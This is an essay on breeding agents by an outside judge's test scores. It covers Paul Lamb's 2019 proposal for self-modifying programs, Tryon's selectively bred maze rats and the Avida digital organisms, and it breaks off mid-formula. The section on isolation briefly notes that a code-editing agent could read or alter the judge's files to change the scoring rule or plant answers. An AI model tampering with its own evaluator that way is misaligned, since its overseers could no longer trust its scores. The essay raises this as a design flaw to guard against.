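# Scoring the Intelligence of Evolving Agents with a Separate Judge

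## A proposal to breed programs by a judge's challenge scores

Selection by test changes a population of agents over generations. The agents can be animals, simulated creatures or computer programs. Someone or something outside the population sets them tasks, scores the results and usually uses the scores to choose which agents reproduce. Biologists have bred rats this way, and computer scientists use the method to produce programs that no person wrote.

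The *judge* is the person, machine or program that sets the tasks and scores the agents from outside the population. A *challenge* is one task with a rule for scoring the result, and a *challenge suite* is all the challenges a judge uses. *Selection* means letting some agents reproduce more than others. Intelligence is harder to score than running speed or milk yield because no instrument measures it directly, and a population bred on a poor test of intelligence will just get good at that test.

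Paul Lamb gave a plain-language version of the idea in *Self-improving intelligence* (2019), a thread on the web forum of Numenta, a company that builds AI on a theory of how the neocortex works. He was trying to build a low-level artificial "organism" and then improve it by selective breeding, with a judge algorithm choosing the parents of each generation. He had split the thread off on 12 March 2019 from a programming question, *SDRClassifier in javascript* (2019). The thread contains a plan and some arguments but no experimental results. However, the plan has nearly all the parts of more developed systems, and other forum members found its weak points within days.

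### How the loop works

The process starts from a seed creature. Lamb wanted it to have the basic components for controlling a body, forming models of itself and its world, and learning to satisfy its needs. He would hard-code only the lowest level of sensing and movement. The creature would learn the rest as it ran, partly by babbling, which means acting at random and observing what happens.

A parent reproduces by copying its own source code, editing the copy and compiling it into a new program, its offspring. Many offspring fail immediately because they crash on starting or loop forever. The judge then tests the interface of those that run, which is the layer of code through which all sensory input reaches the creature and all motor commands leave it. The judge eliminates any creature that has broken its interface, whatever its other abilities. The survivors face challenges in seven categories,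 often with some randomness. In a musical challenge, for example, the creature might listen to a song while the judge measures how quickly and accurately it can mimic what it hears. The judge combines the scores from all seven categories into a single number, the *composite score*.

An ordinary breeding scheme would choose the creatures with the highest composite scores as parents. Lamb's judge instead selects creatures that have written offspring more intelligent than themselves, which is unusual. If S(p) is the composite score of a parent and S(c) that of its offspring, the parent qualifies when S(c) > S(p). So a creature that scores 20 and writes offspring scoring 25 is chosen over one that scores 80 and writes offspring scoring 78. Scores should still climb over time, since each parent had to outscore its own parent, and so scores rise along any surviving lineage. But the scheme rewards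 skill at rewriting code, which doesn't necessarily come with skill at mimicking songs.

There is good reason to judge code edits by their results. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) notes that the outcome of self-modifying code is generally unpredictable, and that evolution can find better ways to modify it only because something measures the effect afterwards.

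The rule requires very reliable scores. *Reliability* is the extent to which repeated measurements rank the agents in the same order, and randomness in the challenges lowers it. The difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. Suppose each composite score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between parent and offspring then has an error of √(25 + 25), or about 7 points. A parent that copied itself exactly would seem to have improved its offspring about half the time, and a parent that scored low by chance would get credit for offspring no better than itself. Reducing the error of the difference to one point by repetition alone would take 50 runs of the suite for every agent. Giving parent and offspring identical challenges, with the same random draws, would probably take less computation.

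Breeders of programs usually call the score itself "fitness". *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* describes fitness in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutating and recombining their code, as quality criteria that are "supposed to capture" how well a program does what an outside user had in mind. A broader definition is more useful for comparing cases. In this sense, *fitness* is whatever decides how many offspring an agent leaves, which may or may not include a judge's score. In Lamb's plan, a creature's fitness depends on whether it runs, whether its interface works and whether its offspring outscore it. Its own composite score matters only as the score its offspring have to beat. Criteria that are "supposed to" capture what a user wanted may lack *validity*, which is how far a score measures what its name says it measures. A score can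 be perfectly reliable and still have no validity.

### The dog show

Lamb compared his judge to the judge of a dog show, who looks only at how the dogs perform and has no need to interpret their neural activity. The comparison conveys his main idea, that the judge is separate from the programs it scores. It is slightly off because at a real show the breeders decide which dogs mate, whereas Lamb's judge both scores the programs and decides which ones breed.

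*Isolation*, the separation of judge from agents, can mean three things: the judge does not see the agents' internals, the agents cannot reach the judge or its answers, or the test runs apart from the agents' normal world. A system can have any of these without the others, so calling a judge "separate" is unclear without saying which kind of separation is meant.

Lamb intended the judge to work without seeing a creature's internals. Another forum member doubted that a programmer could manage this. A show dog already has a working body in the real world, but whoever builds a simulated creature has to connect its neural activity to its movements, which seems to require reading that activity. Lamb answered that fixed low-level code would handle sensing and movement, while the creature's learned models would assemble themselves without labels that a third party could interpret. That seems right,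 provided the simulation and the judge are separate pieces of software, so that the simulation handles the creature's signals continuously and the judge receives the task results.

Keeping the agents away from the judge matters more for Lamb's creatures than for dogs, because the creatures edit source code. A creature that could open the judge's files could change the scoring rule or write the answers into its offspring. The interface gives some protection, since it is the only channel meant for senses and movements, and the judge tests it before scoring anything. That test would catch a broken interface, but not an offspring with an intact interface and an extra routine for reading other files on the same machine. Lamb did not address this case.

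A creature that does well in the test may do badly in the normal world, just as a dog that does well in a show ring may be useless on a farm. At first the test and the normal world would be nearly the same, because Lamb's creatures would have hardly any life outside their challenges and their code editor. But he expected that the same interface could one day connect a sufficiently intelligent creature to something practical, such as a toy robot, and a high score in the challenges wouldn't guarantee that the creature could drive the robot well.

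### Can a judge recognise intelligence from outside?

One member of the forum thought the dog-show judge must know more than Lamb allowed. A dog that brings back a ball may have understood that its master wants the ball, or it may be running around because it is excited. The member argued that to award points for intelligence, the judge needs some sense of which is true, and that a software judge would too.

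Lamb replied that the creature and the judge do different jobs. The creature must know its own internal state to work out which of its models help it meet its needs. The judge only turns task results into composite scores, which requires a simple set of rules but no intelligence. The other member accepted this.

The reply shows that the judge can compute scores without looking inside the agents. Whether those scores measure intelligence is a question of validity, and here the objection keeps some force. The two dogs tie on a single throw, but another challenge could separate them. If the ball is hidden or a stranger throws it, the dog that understood the game will probably do better than the excited one. A challenge makes a *distinction* when one agent does better on it than another, and a judge that never looks inside can learn about inner differences only through distinctions. But if the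 judge keeps using the results to choose which agents to breed, even the hidden-ball test may end up rewarding a narrow trick for finding hidden balls. A *held-out challenge*, one that played no part in selecting or training the agents, guards against this because no lineage can have adapted to it. Lamb's plan did not include a held-out challenge.

Selection also fails if the challenges make too few distinctions. When a member suggested evolving the creatures from scratch, Lamb answered that creatures without some key features of intelligence would be hard to compare. Without "granular enough comparisons", he would have to wait a long time for several properties to line up by chance and register as an improvement. The other member agreed that selection could stall like this. If a hundred newborn creatures all score zero, their scores give no basis for choosing among them, even if one is a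 single edit away from success. Lamb's solution was to build a seed creature that could already do something, and he found it easier to imagine suitable challenges for such a creature. His musical example also helps, because speed and accuracy can be scored by degree rather than as pass or fail.

A different commenter attributed the coarseness to the creatures. He advised Lamb to arrange things so that a small change in the design never produces a large change in behaviour and ideally always produces a small one. Evolution could then move downhill in small steps, and in a system with many adjustable parameters it would seldom find every direction blocked. This is sensible advice for tuning the numerical weights of a neural network, but it doesn't suit source code, where deleting one bracket can stop the whole program and rewording a comment does nothing. Lamb said he could not imagine how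 to enforce such a constraint on creatures that rewrite their own source, and refining the scoring would not solve that problem.

### A judge that stays the same while its challenges grow

In one post Lamb wrote that the judge does not need to "change what it does over time". In another he said the interface would let him write new challenges as the generations became more intelligent, or when an area needed more pressure. Later in *Self-improving intelligence* he repeated that new and updated challenges would be "added on the fly".

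The two statements are compatible if "judge" means only the program that runs the tests and adds up the results, since that program can follow the same rules forever while its challenge suite grows. But Lamb would also be judging, because he would watch the creatures from outside the population, decide where they were weak and write harder challenges. If the judge includes both Lamb and the program, it changes in response to the agents. That makes the plan a mild case of *co-evolution*, a process in which the challenges or the judge change along with the agents.

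The parent rule's comparison, S(c) > S(p), makes sense only when both creatures have taken the same challenges. If a parent scored 40 on last month's suite and its offspring scores 35 on a harder one, the offspring may well be better. The judge would therefore have to retest the living parents after every addition to the suite. Similarly, a composite of 60 in generation 10 would not mean the same as a composite of 60 in generation 50 unless Lamb kept some set of challenges fixed to measure progress.

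### Seven intelligences and one general factor

The seven categories come from the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose book *Frames of Mind* (1983) described human intelligence as several separate faculties. Lamb listed them as musical-rhythmic, visual-spatial, verbal-linguistic, logical-mathematical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Although he knew that mainstream psychology had widely criticised the theory, he used it as a basis for building challenges that target different aspects of intelligence.

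The main evidence against the theory is that human abilities are not very separate. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so that a table of correlations between tests contains mostly positive numbers, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables that could account for such a table. In the simplest version a single variable g, the *general factor*, does the job. Each test score is then

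x = a·g + e

where a is the test's loading, meaning how strongly it depends on g, and e is whatever is specific to that test. With standardised scores and unrelated specific parts, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 correlate at 0.4. If Gardner's faculties were fully independent, tests from different faculties would correlate at about zero and no general factor would appear.

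Visser tested this in *Beyond g* by giving 200 people a test of general cognitive ability and two measures for each of Gardner's eight domains, which by then included a naturalistic one. All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with the general test, the correlations among the domain tests showed a positive manifold, and factor analysis found a large general factor. A mathematical reasoning test and a classification task from the naturalistic domain had the highest loadings on this factor. However, the musical measures, the bodily-kinesthetic measures and one of the intrapersonal measures did not correlate significantly with general ability.

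The dispute continued in print. The library catalogue Digitale Bibliotheek lists a 2006 journal article by Visser with the same title as the thesis, and in the same issue a response to Gardner on g and the measurement of multiple intelligences. Also in 2006, Gardner and Moran replied to another critic, Lynn Waterhouse, in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*. Gardner himself acknowledges that "there are generally positive correlations" among tests for different faculties, in a passage reproduced in RIOT IQ's *are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*. RIOT IQ, which sells intelligence tests, reads the passage as a dismissal of the evidence.

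None of this weakens Lamb's use of the categories much. He needed a checklist to keep him from writing only logic puzzles, and a checklist can do that even if the faculties on it overlap in people. Whether they would overlap in his creatures is unknown. The general factor is a finding about how people differ from one another, and a population of programs might not have one, in which case a creature could mimic songs very well and fail at everything else.

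The judge could correlate the seven category scores across the population to see how much they overlap, which affects what the composite means. If the seven scores have equal spread and every pair correlates at r, each category correlates with their average at √((1 + 6r)/7). At r = 0 this is 0.38, so the judge can infer little about a creature's score in any one category from its composite. At r = 0.3 it is 0.63, and at r = 1 the seven categories are one test repeated seven times. The lower the correlations, the more the result depends on how the judge combines the scores, which is a separate problem.

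If musical and bodily skill are nearly unrelated to general ability in people, then a composite that gives them two sevenths of the weight is a diluted measure of general ability, at least as psychologists use the term. Intrapersonal intelligence is also hard to score with a judge that never looks inside a creature, because the judge cannot check the creature's self-knowledge against its actual internal state. The judge would need an indirect challenge, such as asking the creature to predict its score on the next task and comparing the prediction with the result.

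### How little intelligence is enough?

Lamb wanted to find what he called, in *Self-improving intelligence*, the "minimum level of intelligence" that a system needs to modify its own source code and produce more intelligent versions of itself, which can then do the same. Many people he had talked to seemed to regard human-level AI as a magical threshold for this runaway improvement, often called the singularity. He doubted this and hoped to demonstrate that much simpler systems could do it. He did not expect to make a useful product, at least not directly.

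Another member asked how much intelligence there is in evolution, giving the apple tree as an example. There is none, yet evolution has produced improvements. Lamb conceded the point and said that a better analogy was the breeding of genetically modified organisms, where someone causes the new trait deliberately instead of waiting for it. If scores rise over the generations in his experiment, the parents' intelligence may have had nothing to do with it, because random edits and a strict judge might have done as well. The plan as Lamb described it has no comparison to test this. It would need a second population in which a simple routine makes random edits, with the same judge and the same number of offspring. Only an advantage over that population would show that the parents' intelligence contributed anything.

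Most of the forum worried about an earlier step, producing programs that work at all. One member said that a million monkeys writing code would hardly ever produce a program that even compiles. He proposed small modules with adjustable settings, so that every combination would at least be correct code. A newcomer suggested a special-purpose language for describing brain-like networks. Lamb also expected "many, many failures", but hoped the creatures would gradually learn which patterns of editing don't crash a program. He resisted the modules because a creature that could only rearrange them could never improve the artificial neuron inside one. But he admitted that a low-level intelligence might be unable to learn any useful coding patterns, and its edits would then always be random. Coding agents built on language models now do something similar to what he wanted, but they start out knowing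 how to program.

The programming language Push solves this problem differently. *Optimising Optimisers with Push GP* (2019) explains that Push's type system makes every randomly generated program syntactically valid. Push keeps a separate stack, or pile of values, for each type of data. An instruction takes the values it needs from the right stacks and puts its result back, or does nothing if the values are missing. In *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (2010), Spector gives a program that multiplies 2 by 3, adds 4.1 to 5.2 and combines "true" and "false" with a logical "or". It leaves 6, 9.3 and "true" on the stacks. The results stay the same when he shuffles the program and adds two instructions that have too few values to work on. In most languages, a program shuffled like this would produce an error. A program that runs may still be useless or never stop, but it gives the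 judge something to score.

Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, developed Push partly to study what he called *autoconstructive evolution*, in which evolving programs make their own offspring as well as solve the problem they are given. The method of making offspring is part of each program, so it can evolve too. When another member posted a link about this, Lamb recognised the idea and said there was "even a term" for what he was trying to build.

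The resemblance is closest in AutoPush, which Spector presented in 2010. It marks each improvement in a lineage's problem solving as 1, each decline as −1 and each repeat as 0, then averages the marks, giving recent generations more weight. Lineages that improve too little cannot reproduce. This is nearly Lamb's parent rule applied over several generations, which should make it less sensitive to a single lucky score. However, AutoPush also prefers parents that solve the problem well themselves, while Lamb's rule depends only on the gain. AutoPush's preliminary successes were small, such as finding the formula y = x³ − 2x² − x from examples. In one lineage, the method of reproduction changed without anybody designing the change. An early ancestor made children by putting one random instruction in front of a copy of itself. Six generations later, a descendant was adding a random instruction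 to each of its two halves, and one of its children solved the problem.

Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016) reported a harder test in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*. They gave a system called AutoDoG a problem from a set of programming exercises: print a text with every space replaced by a line break, and return the number of non-whitespace characters. AutoDoG found general solutions in roughly 5 to 10% of runs. The best earlier work, using mutation and recombination methods designed by people, had reached about 50%. Evolved editing could therefore solve a real problem, but much less often than hand-designed editing. The team did not know which features of AutoDoG were responsible for its success.

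Programs that make exact copies of themselves have to be kept out, because one that solves the problem fairly well will quickly fill the population, after which nothing can evolve. AutoDoG therefore makes each new program produce a few trial children, and admits the program only if the children differ from it and from one another, some by more than others. The system replaces a program that fails this test with a random one. In the one successful run that Spector and colleagues examined closely, the winning lineage descended from such a replacement, which entered in generation 91. This is a single run, and they call their data anecdotal, but it suggests that a population's apparent skill may owe much to chance. Lamb's parent rule would also hold back exact copies, since a copy does not outscore its parent, but only if the scores are reliable enough to show it.

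The following year, Spector and Moscovici (2017) reported two further milestones in *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*. In a talk that same year, Spector (2017) still described the approach as "like genetic programming, but harder and less successful!" and added, with a question mark, that it might have greater potential.

Posts in Lamb's thread stopped on 24 March 2019. He had not reported a working system by then and seems not to have done so since. Near the end of *Self-improving intelligence*, the member who had pointed Lamb to Push described his own attempt at programs that improve themselves. He had so far spent six years on a language in which they could run without crashing, and was testing it on mathematical tasks. He wrote that the self-improvement was complicated enough, but that he was starting to think the fitness function was the bigger problem.

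## Rats bred by an automatic maze

In 1927 the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats at the University of California according to how many wrong turns they made in a maze. Like the dog-show judge in Lamb's plan, he scored only performance, but he used real animals and continued for at least eighteen generations. This produced two lines of rats whose scores hardly overlapped. Psychologists then spent decades working out what those scores had measured.

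### The maze and the mating rule

*The Inheritance of Behavior* (McClearn, 1962) describes a disappointing earlier attempt by Tryon's colleague Edward Tolman. Tolman ran 82 rats through an enclosed maze and roughly combined their errors, running times and perfect runs to choose nine males and nine females to found a "bright" line, and the same number to found a "dull" one. *Behavior Genetics* (Fuller, 1960) reports that the bright line averaged 6.2 errors in the first generation and the dull line 15.7, but in the second the averages were 10.5 and 14.4. Tolman had mated brothers with sisters, and he suspected that inbreeding had weakened the rats. His maze had also turned out to be rather unreliable, and if luck decides much of a rat's score, many of the chosen parents are merely lucky, which their offspring can't inherit.

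Tolman, Tryon and Jeffress therefore developed a maze that recorded results automatically, and Tryon started again with 142 unselected rats. The new maze was a chain of 17 T-shaped junctions, each with one arm that led onward and one that was a blind alley. Each rat ran the maze 19 times for food. Its score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley, so lower scores were better.

*The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) quotes Tryon's account of the controls. A mechanical device delivered each rat into the maze without anyone handling it, and an electric recorder scored its performance. This guarded against human error, since a handler may grip one rat more roughly than another, and an observer counting wrong turns by eye may miss some or see what he hopes to see. Tryon also standardised the rats' care and breeding, and kept all these controls the same for eleven years.

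The set-up had all three kinds of isolation. The recorder registered where a rat went but nothing about its brain. The rats could change the tally only by running differently, and the maze was separate from the cages they lived in. The judge was Tryon and his machine together, because the machine counted the errors and he decided which rats would mate.

He mated the brightest rats within each of the brightest litters, and the dullest within each of the dullest. A rat's own score depends partly on chance, but its litter-mates share many of its genes, so their scores help predict whether its offspring will do well.

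Hall also describes an experiment by Rundquist that suggests how much family records matter. Rundquist bred rats for how much they ran in a revolving drum. For four generations he mated the most active rats together and the least active together, regardless of how active their parents had been. In the fourth generation, males in the active group averaged 143,000 turns in 15 days, and males in the inactive group averaged 129,000. Rundquist then bred within each line, and in the next generation the averages were 141,000 and 31,000. By the twelfth generation they were 123,000 and 6,000.

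Tryon's two lines differed little in the first generation, but by the seventh the worst bright rats did about as well as the best dull ones. After that, further selection had almost no effect. Tryon thought that many genes each affected the scores slightly, and that selection sorted the helpful versions into one line and the unhelpful versions into the other. Once the versions are sorted, selection has little left to act on. Yet *Individual Differences*, Tryon's 1942 textbook chapter, reports that the rats within each line still varied considerably, and that more selection did not reduce the variation.

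W. T. Heron repeated the experiment with different rats and a different automatic maze. In Fuller's figures, Heron's bright line averaged 56 errors in the first generation and 47 in the sixteenth, while his dull line went from 63 to 116. In the fifteenth generation, though, both lines did far worse, with the bright rats averaging 149 errors and the dull rats 195. Something other than selection must have affected all the rats. A breeder with only a bright line might have concluded that the breeding had failed, but Heron could compare his with the dull line, which still made more errors.

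### Could the experimenters have produced the difference?

A later experiment made some readers doubt that genes had anything to do with it. Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat*, examined whether experimenters unconsciously influence their animals. Rosenthal describes one experiment in which twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain. Six students heard that their rats came from stock bred to run a maze well. The other six heard that their rats could be expected to run it poorly for genetic reasons. *The Large Effects of Dr. Robert Rosenthal* (Journey2Psychology, 2019) stresses that the label was the only difference between the groups. The supposedly bright rats still did better. A student who expects a clever rat may well handle it more gently or encourage it more.

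*Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online history of the work, argues against the suggestion that Tryon's lines were an artefact of this kind. Its best argument is that nobody handled the rats during his tests, so nobody could have passed on an expectation by touch or miscounted in favour of a preferred rat. It also points out that the difference produced by the students' expectations was far smaller than the gap Tryon reached within a few generations. Genetic changes accumulate over generations, and there is no obvious reason why the effects of expectations would.

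The same page criticizes the 1963 study for using one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make a result look more significant. Even so, the differences were barely significant. According to the page, nobody seems to have repeated the rat experiment, but this is doubtful because Journey2Psychology mentions Rosenthal's later work on rat labels with Reed Lawson at Ohio State University. Rosenthal and Fode also ran a related experiment in which people rated photographs of faces. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, repeated it with three groups of experimenters and found no sign that their expectations affected the ratings.

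The reply works for the test itself, but people still fed and housed the rats between tests, and presumably knew which line each rat belonged to. Tryon's standard care procedures were meant to deal with this, but no machine enforced them. Still, small differences in care seem unlikely to have produced two lines that barely overlapped.

### One number under several names

Tryon had measured the reliability of his mazes with unusual care. He took 141 rats from two large colonies and ran them 19 times through the seventeen-blind maze, which he called Maze X. After a week's rest and some practice, he ran them 19 times through a twenty-blind one, Maze Y. To find the reliability of a score, he recommended adding up each rat's errors on the odd-numbered runs and on the even-numbered runs, and then correlating the two totals. Each total covers only half the runs, so the correlation understates the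 reliability of the full score. A standard formula corrects for this:

r = 2h / (1 + h)

where h is the correlation between the halves and r is the reliability of the whole. For errors from the second run onward, the reliability was .99 on Maze X and .97 on Maze Y. Working backwards, .99 implies a correlation of .98 between the halves. The rankings lasted, too. When Tryon tested groups of rats on Maze X again after six to eight months, more than a third of a rat's life, the new scores correlated with the old at about .8.

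The correlation between total errors on the two mazes was .77. Random error in either score lowers such a correlation, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities removes that effect:

.77 / √(.99 × .97) = .79

Squaring .79 gives about .62, so even with perfect measurement, a rat's standing on one maze would account for about 62% of the variation on the other. The remaining 38% comes from the particular maze, or perhaps from the order of testing, since every rat ran Maze X first. Other laboratories found correlations between pairs of mazes as low as .50.

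The correlations disappeared outside mazes. Psychologists at Stanford tested rats in a T-maze, in a problem box where they had to work treadles to reach food, and in a box where they had to learn to choose a lit or a dark alley. Each measure was highly reliable, but the correlations between the three kinds of task were zero. Tryon concluded that there was "no such fact as general learning ability" in the rat, only a number of separate abilities. Human scores on different tests, by contrast, tend to correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. Some of the rats came from inbred stock, and genetically similar animals vary less, which can hide a correlation. But each test ranked the rats consistently, so there must have been real differences to correlate.

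A score can even be consistent when the animals are not doing the task. Tryon describes an experiment by Yoshioka in which rats chose between a long and a short path to food. For one group the paths were almost equal in length, and on average the rats chose the short one no more often than the long one. Individual scores were still highly consistent, because each rat had a habit of turning to one side and the short path was always on the same side for that rat. Rats that habitually turned toward the short path scored well every time. Anyone who looked only at the reliability would have thought this was a good test of judging distance.

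Tryon advised experimenters to name the exact measure rather than an ability. Instead of "maze ability", they should write something like "total blind entrances in a given 10-unit T-maze during 30 trials" and describe the conditions in full. A shorter name such as "maze learning" would do as long as they remembered that it referred only to that maze.

The rule is useful because a score's validity depends partly on what the score is called. Tryon's total is almost certainly a valid measure of blind entrances in Maze X and, judging by the .77, a fairly good measure of skill in T-mazes. The zero correlations are strong evidence against calling it a measure of learning ability, and calling it a measure of intelligence would be an even broader claim.

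Tryon thought validity should be judged mainly by careful analysis of the task, and that correlations with other tests helped little. His own chapter suggests otherwise, because without those correlations "learning ability" would have looked like a sensible name. He also didn't follow his rule very strictly, since he called his lines bright and dull, names that remained in use.

### What the bright rats were good at

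To find out what the maze score depended on, Tryon changed the maze after ordinary rats had learned it. When he turned off the lights, the rats' ranking stayed almost the same, with correlations of .98 and .93 in two groups after correction for random error. When he removed the third to sixth junctions, so that the sequence of movements the rats had learned no longer worked, the correlation for errors at the junctions after the gap was .94. Sight and memorised movements therefore explained little of the difference between good and bad runners. Tryon thought the good runners had formed a better general sense of direction and distance.

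Krechevsky found something similar in the two bred lines, using a problem with no solution. The rat had to choose between alleys that differed in position and lighting, and the correct one varied at random, so any regular pattern in its choices was its own guess about the rule. Hall reports that bright rats tended to guess by position and dull rats by light and dark, while unselected rats did both about equally. Tryon's maze was a spatial problem, so it may have happened to suit the bright line.

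In 1949 Searle gave the two lines a much wider set of tests, covering learning for food, learning to escape from water, activity and fear. Bright rats learned better when hungry, and dull rats learned better when they had to get out of water. On three of five maze measures the dull rats equalled or beat the bright ones. Fuller also reports that Searle compared ten bright and ten dull rats on 30 measures and correlated each rat's profile with every other rat's. The average correlation was .59 between two bright rats, .53 between two dull rats and −.19 between a bright rat and a dull one. The lines differed in a whole set of traits, including learning.

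Two of these traits could have affected the original scores directly. The bright rats were more strongly driven by food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, and the dull rats were afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. The machinery that kept human handlers out of the test may therefore have introduced its own bias, in favour of rats that didn't mind it. Fear is harder to dismiss as an explanation than appetite. Appetite probably doesn't account for the whole difference in learning, because Tryon told Fuller of unpublished work in which the difference persisted despite drastic changes in motivation.

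The clearest reversal came twenty years later, when Markowitz and Sorrells (1969), in *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*, tested 14 descendants of the bright line and 11 of the dull line. Their automatic apparatus consisted of two Y-shaped mazes joined at the stem. On each trial, the rat had ten seconds to leave its compartment and choose correctly between a lit and a dark one at the far end to avoid an electric shock. The lit compartment was correct at first. Each time the rat made ten correct choices in a row, the correct compartment switched, up to three times in all. Averaged over the four problems, the dull line needed 92.7 trials to learn the rule and made 37.0 errors, while the bright line needed 119.3 trials and made 51.0 errors.

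Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, tested whether the bright rats had done worse only because they coped badly with shocks. They ran 24 rats on the same kind of problem, using food instead of shocks. The dull line did better again, this time with no overlap between the two lines on any measure. Including their smaller studies, they had by then tested 100 rats in about 60,000 trials. Experimenters' expectations are unlikely to explain the result, because anyone who believed the labels would have expected the bright line to do better.

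Both teams also tried a simple spatial problem, in which the correct side was first right and then left, or the reverse, and found no difference between the lines. Markowitz and Becker suspected that the problem was too easy, since all the rats solved it very quickly. If so, the result is only weak evidence that the lines were equally good at spatial problems.

According to McClearn, Tryon's lines had bred without selection since the twenty-first generation, so these rats could have drifted from the ones Tryon selected. The dull line also didn't win every visual test. Markowitz and Sorrells cite a study in which bright rats were better at telling horizontal stripes from vertical ones. Still, Krechevsky had seen the dull line's preference for visual cues after only about seven generations of selection, so drift probably doesn't explain all of that preference.

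### Looking inside the rats

Krech, Rosenzweig, Bennett and their collaborators examined the brains of descendants of the two lines to find out what made the bright rats bright. They found that the bright rats had higher activity of cholinesterase in the cortex. This enzyme breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The team proposed that the extra activity was associated with more efficient signalling, and hence with better learning.

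McClearn describes two ways they then tested the idea. First, they crossed the lines and mated the hybrids with each other, which reshuffles the genes. If the same genes caused both high enzyme activity and good learning, the two traits should have stayed together in the grandchildren. Instead, the rats with more enzyme activity tended to make more errors. Second, the team bred new lines for enzyme activity alone, and the high-activity rats were generally the poorer learners. The researchers turned to a more complicated theory, in which the balance between the enzyme and acetylcholine matters.

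The first finding had looked convincing because the two lines differed in both respects. But each line descends from a few chosen parents and can inherit their other peculiarities by chance. With only two lines, almost any such peculiarity will seem to be linked to the score. Crossing the lines was a much better test. A judge who reads an agent's internals to find out why it scores well runs the same risk of picking out a trait that accompanies the high score only by chance.

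### A different upbringing

A difference between bred lines can also depend on how the animals grow up. The best-known experiment on this used different rats, which Thompson had bred at McGill University. For a broader test than Tryon's single maze, he used 24 problems in a square enclosure, where barriers in different positions blocked the way from the start to the food. Before scoring the rats, he gave them long practice on simple problems to reduce the effects of fear and motivation. Fuller reports that Thompson's bright and dull lines separated within a few generations and were later about equal in emotionality, so Thompson seems to have avoided at least one of the side effects that Searle found in Tryon's lines.

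Zubek later kept these lines at the University of Manitoba. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, raised young rats from both lines in enriched or restricted surroundings and compared them with rats of the same line from ordinary laboratory cages. The enriched groups lived together among many objects. Enrichment made no difference to the bright rats, but the dull rats improved to match them in learning. In restricted surroundings, the dull rats did no worse than usual, but the bright rats fell to their level.

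So the inherited difference appeared under ordinary conditions but not under the other two. Selection had acted on how rats develop in ordinary cages. The enriched bright rats may also have improved without showing it, because the problems were too easy. The result for the dull rats fits later work. *Psychobiology of plasticity* (1996), a review of research since the 1960s, reports that enriched early experience improved rats' performance on several learning tests, and that differences in experience changed the thickness of the cortex and the branching of its nerve cells.

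### How a heritable score can be narrow

Successful selection proves that genes affect a score, but not how they affect it. Genes that made a rat hungrier, calmer among moving doors or better at keeping its direction would all have reduced the number of times it entered a blind alley. Tryon chose which rats to mate by this number, so he could not have distinguished between these genes, even with a more accurate recorder.

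Tryon gives a genetic argument for why an inherited ability need not be a general one. Suppose genes A, B, C and D affect one behaviour, such as maze running, and genes H, I, J and K affect another, such as opening a problem box. Both abilities are then heritable, but in a population that mates at random they will be uncorrelated because they share no genes. The more genes two abilities share, the higher their correlation, provided that the environment is the same for all.

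Conversely, two abilities can correlate even when no gene affects both. If good maze runners happen to mate with good box openers for several generations, the helpful versions of all eight genes will collect in the same families, and the two abilities will correlate. A breeder who chooses parents on a composite score can unintentionally produce this correlation and may mistake it for a general ability.

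Tryon chose parents only by their performance in one maze. On his account, eighteen generations of selection would sort A to D almost completely and leave H to K to chance, and a rat from the bright line would have no particular advantage with a problem box.

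## Digital organisms rewarded for logic tasks

Tryon could count his rats' wrong turns, but he could not see which genes had changed or in what order. Researchers who breed computer programs can record every mutation and rerun an experiment with one reward removed, which lets them find out which easier tasks a population needs before it can perform a hard one. The best-known experiments of this kind used Avida, a software platform for self-copying programs that its developers call digital organisms.

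In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke trace the platform to an idea of the physicist Chris Adami, who in 1992 wanted programs to evolve solutions to mathematical problems, such as adding two numbers, without forcing any particular method on them. He monitored each program's inputs and outputs and gave extra processor time to any program that output the sum of two inputs. The following year, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him to build Avida.

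### Earning processor time

Each organism has a genome, which is a loop of instructions, and a simple virtual processor that executes them in order. There are 26 possible instructions. To reproduce, the organism reserves some memory, copies its instructions there one at a time and splits off the copy. The copying command occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the right one, and some divisions add or drop an instruction. These changes are accidental, unlike the edits Lamb wanted his creatures to make. As in Push, every sequence of instructions is a legal program, though most mutations are harmful or have no effect.

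In the experiments below, the organisms lived on a grid of 3,600 cells. A newborn went into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, and the previous occupant died. Organisms that copied themselves quickly therefore spread and displaced slower ones, without anyone choosing the parents.

The judge influences this competition by changing how fast the organisms run. An organism can read in 32-bit numbers and output a result. An automatic check compares the result with the correct answers for nine logic functions. A correct answer multiplies the organism's speed by the reward for that function. The organism gets no reward if any bit is wrong or if it has already performed that function.

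| Function | The output bit is 1 when | Fewest NANDs needed | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input bit is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 (or the reverse) | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one of them is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 (or the reverse) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | exactly one of them is 1 | 4 | 16 |
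| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

NAND is the only logic operation among the 26 instructions, so organisms have to build all the other functions from it. Devosoft's *Design of Logic Environments*, a guide by Avida's developers, uses the smallest number of NANDs needed to build a function as a rough measure of its difficulty. The reward is 2ⁿ, where n is that number.

Rewards multiply together, and an organism's expected rate of reproduction is

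fitness = (L / E) × M

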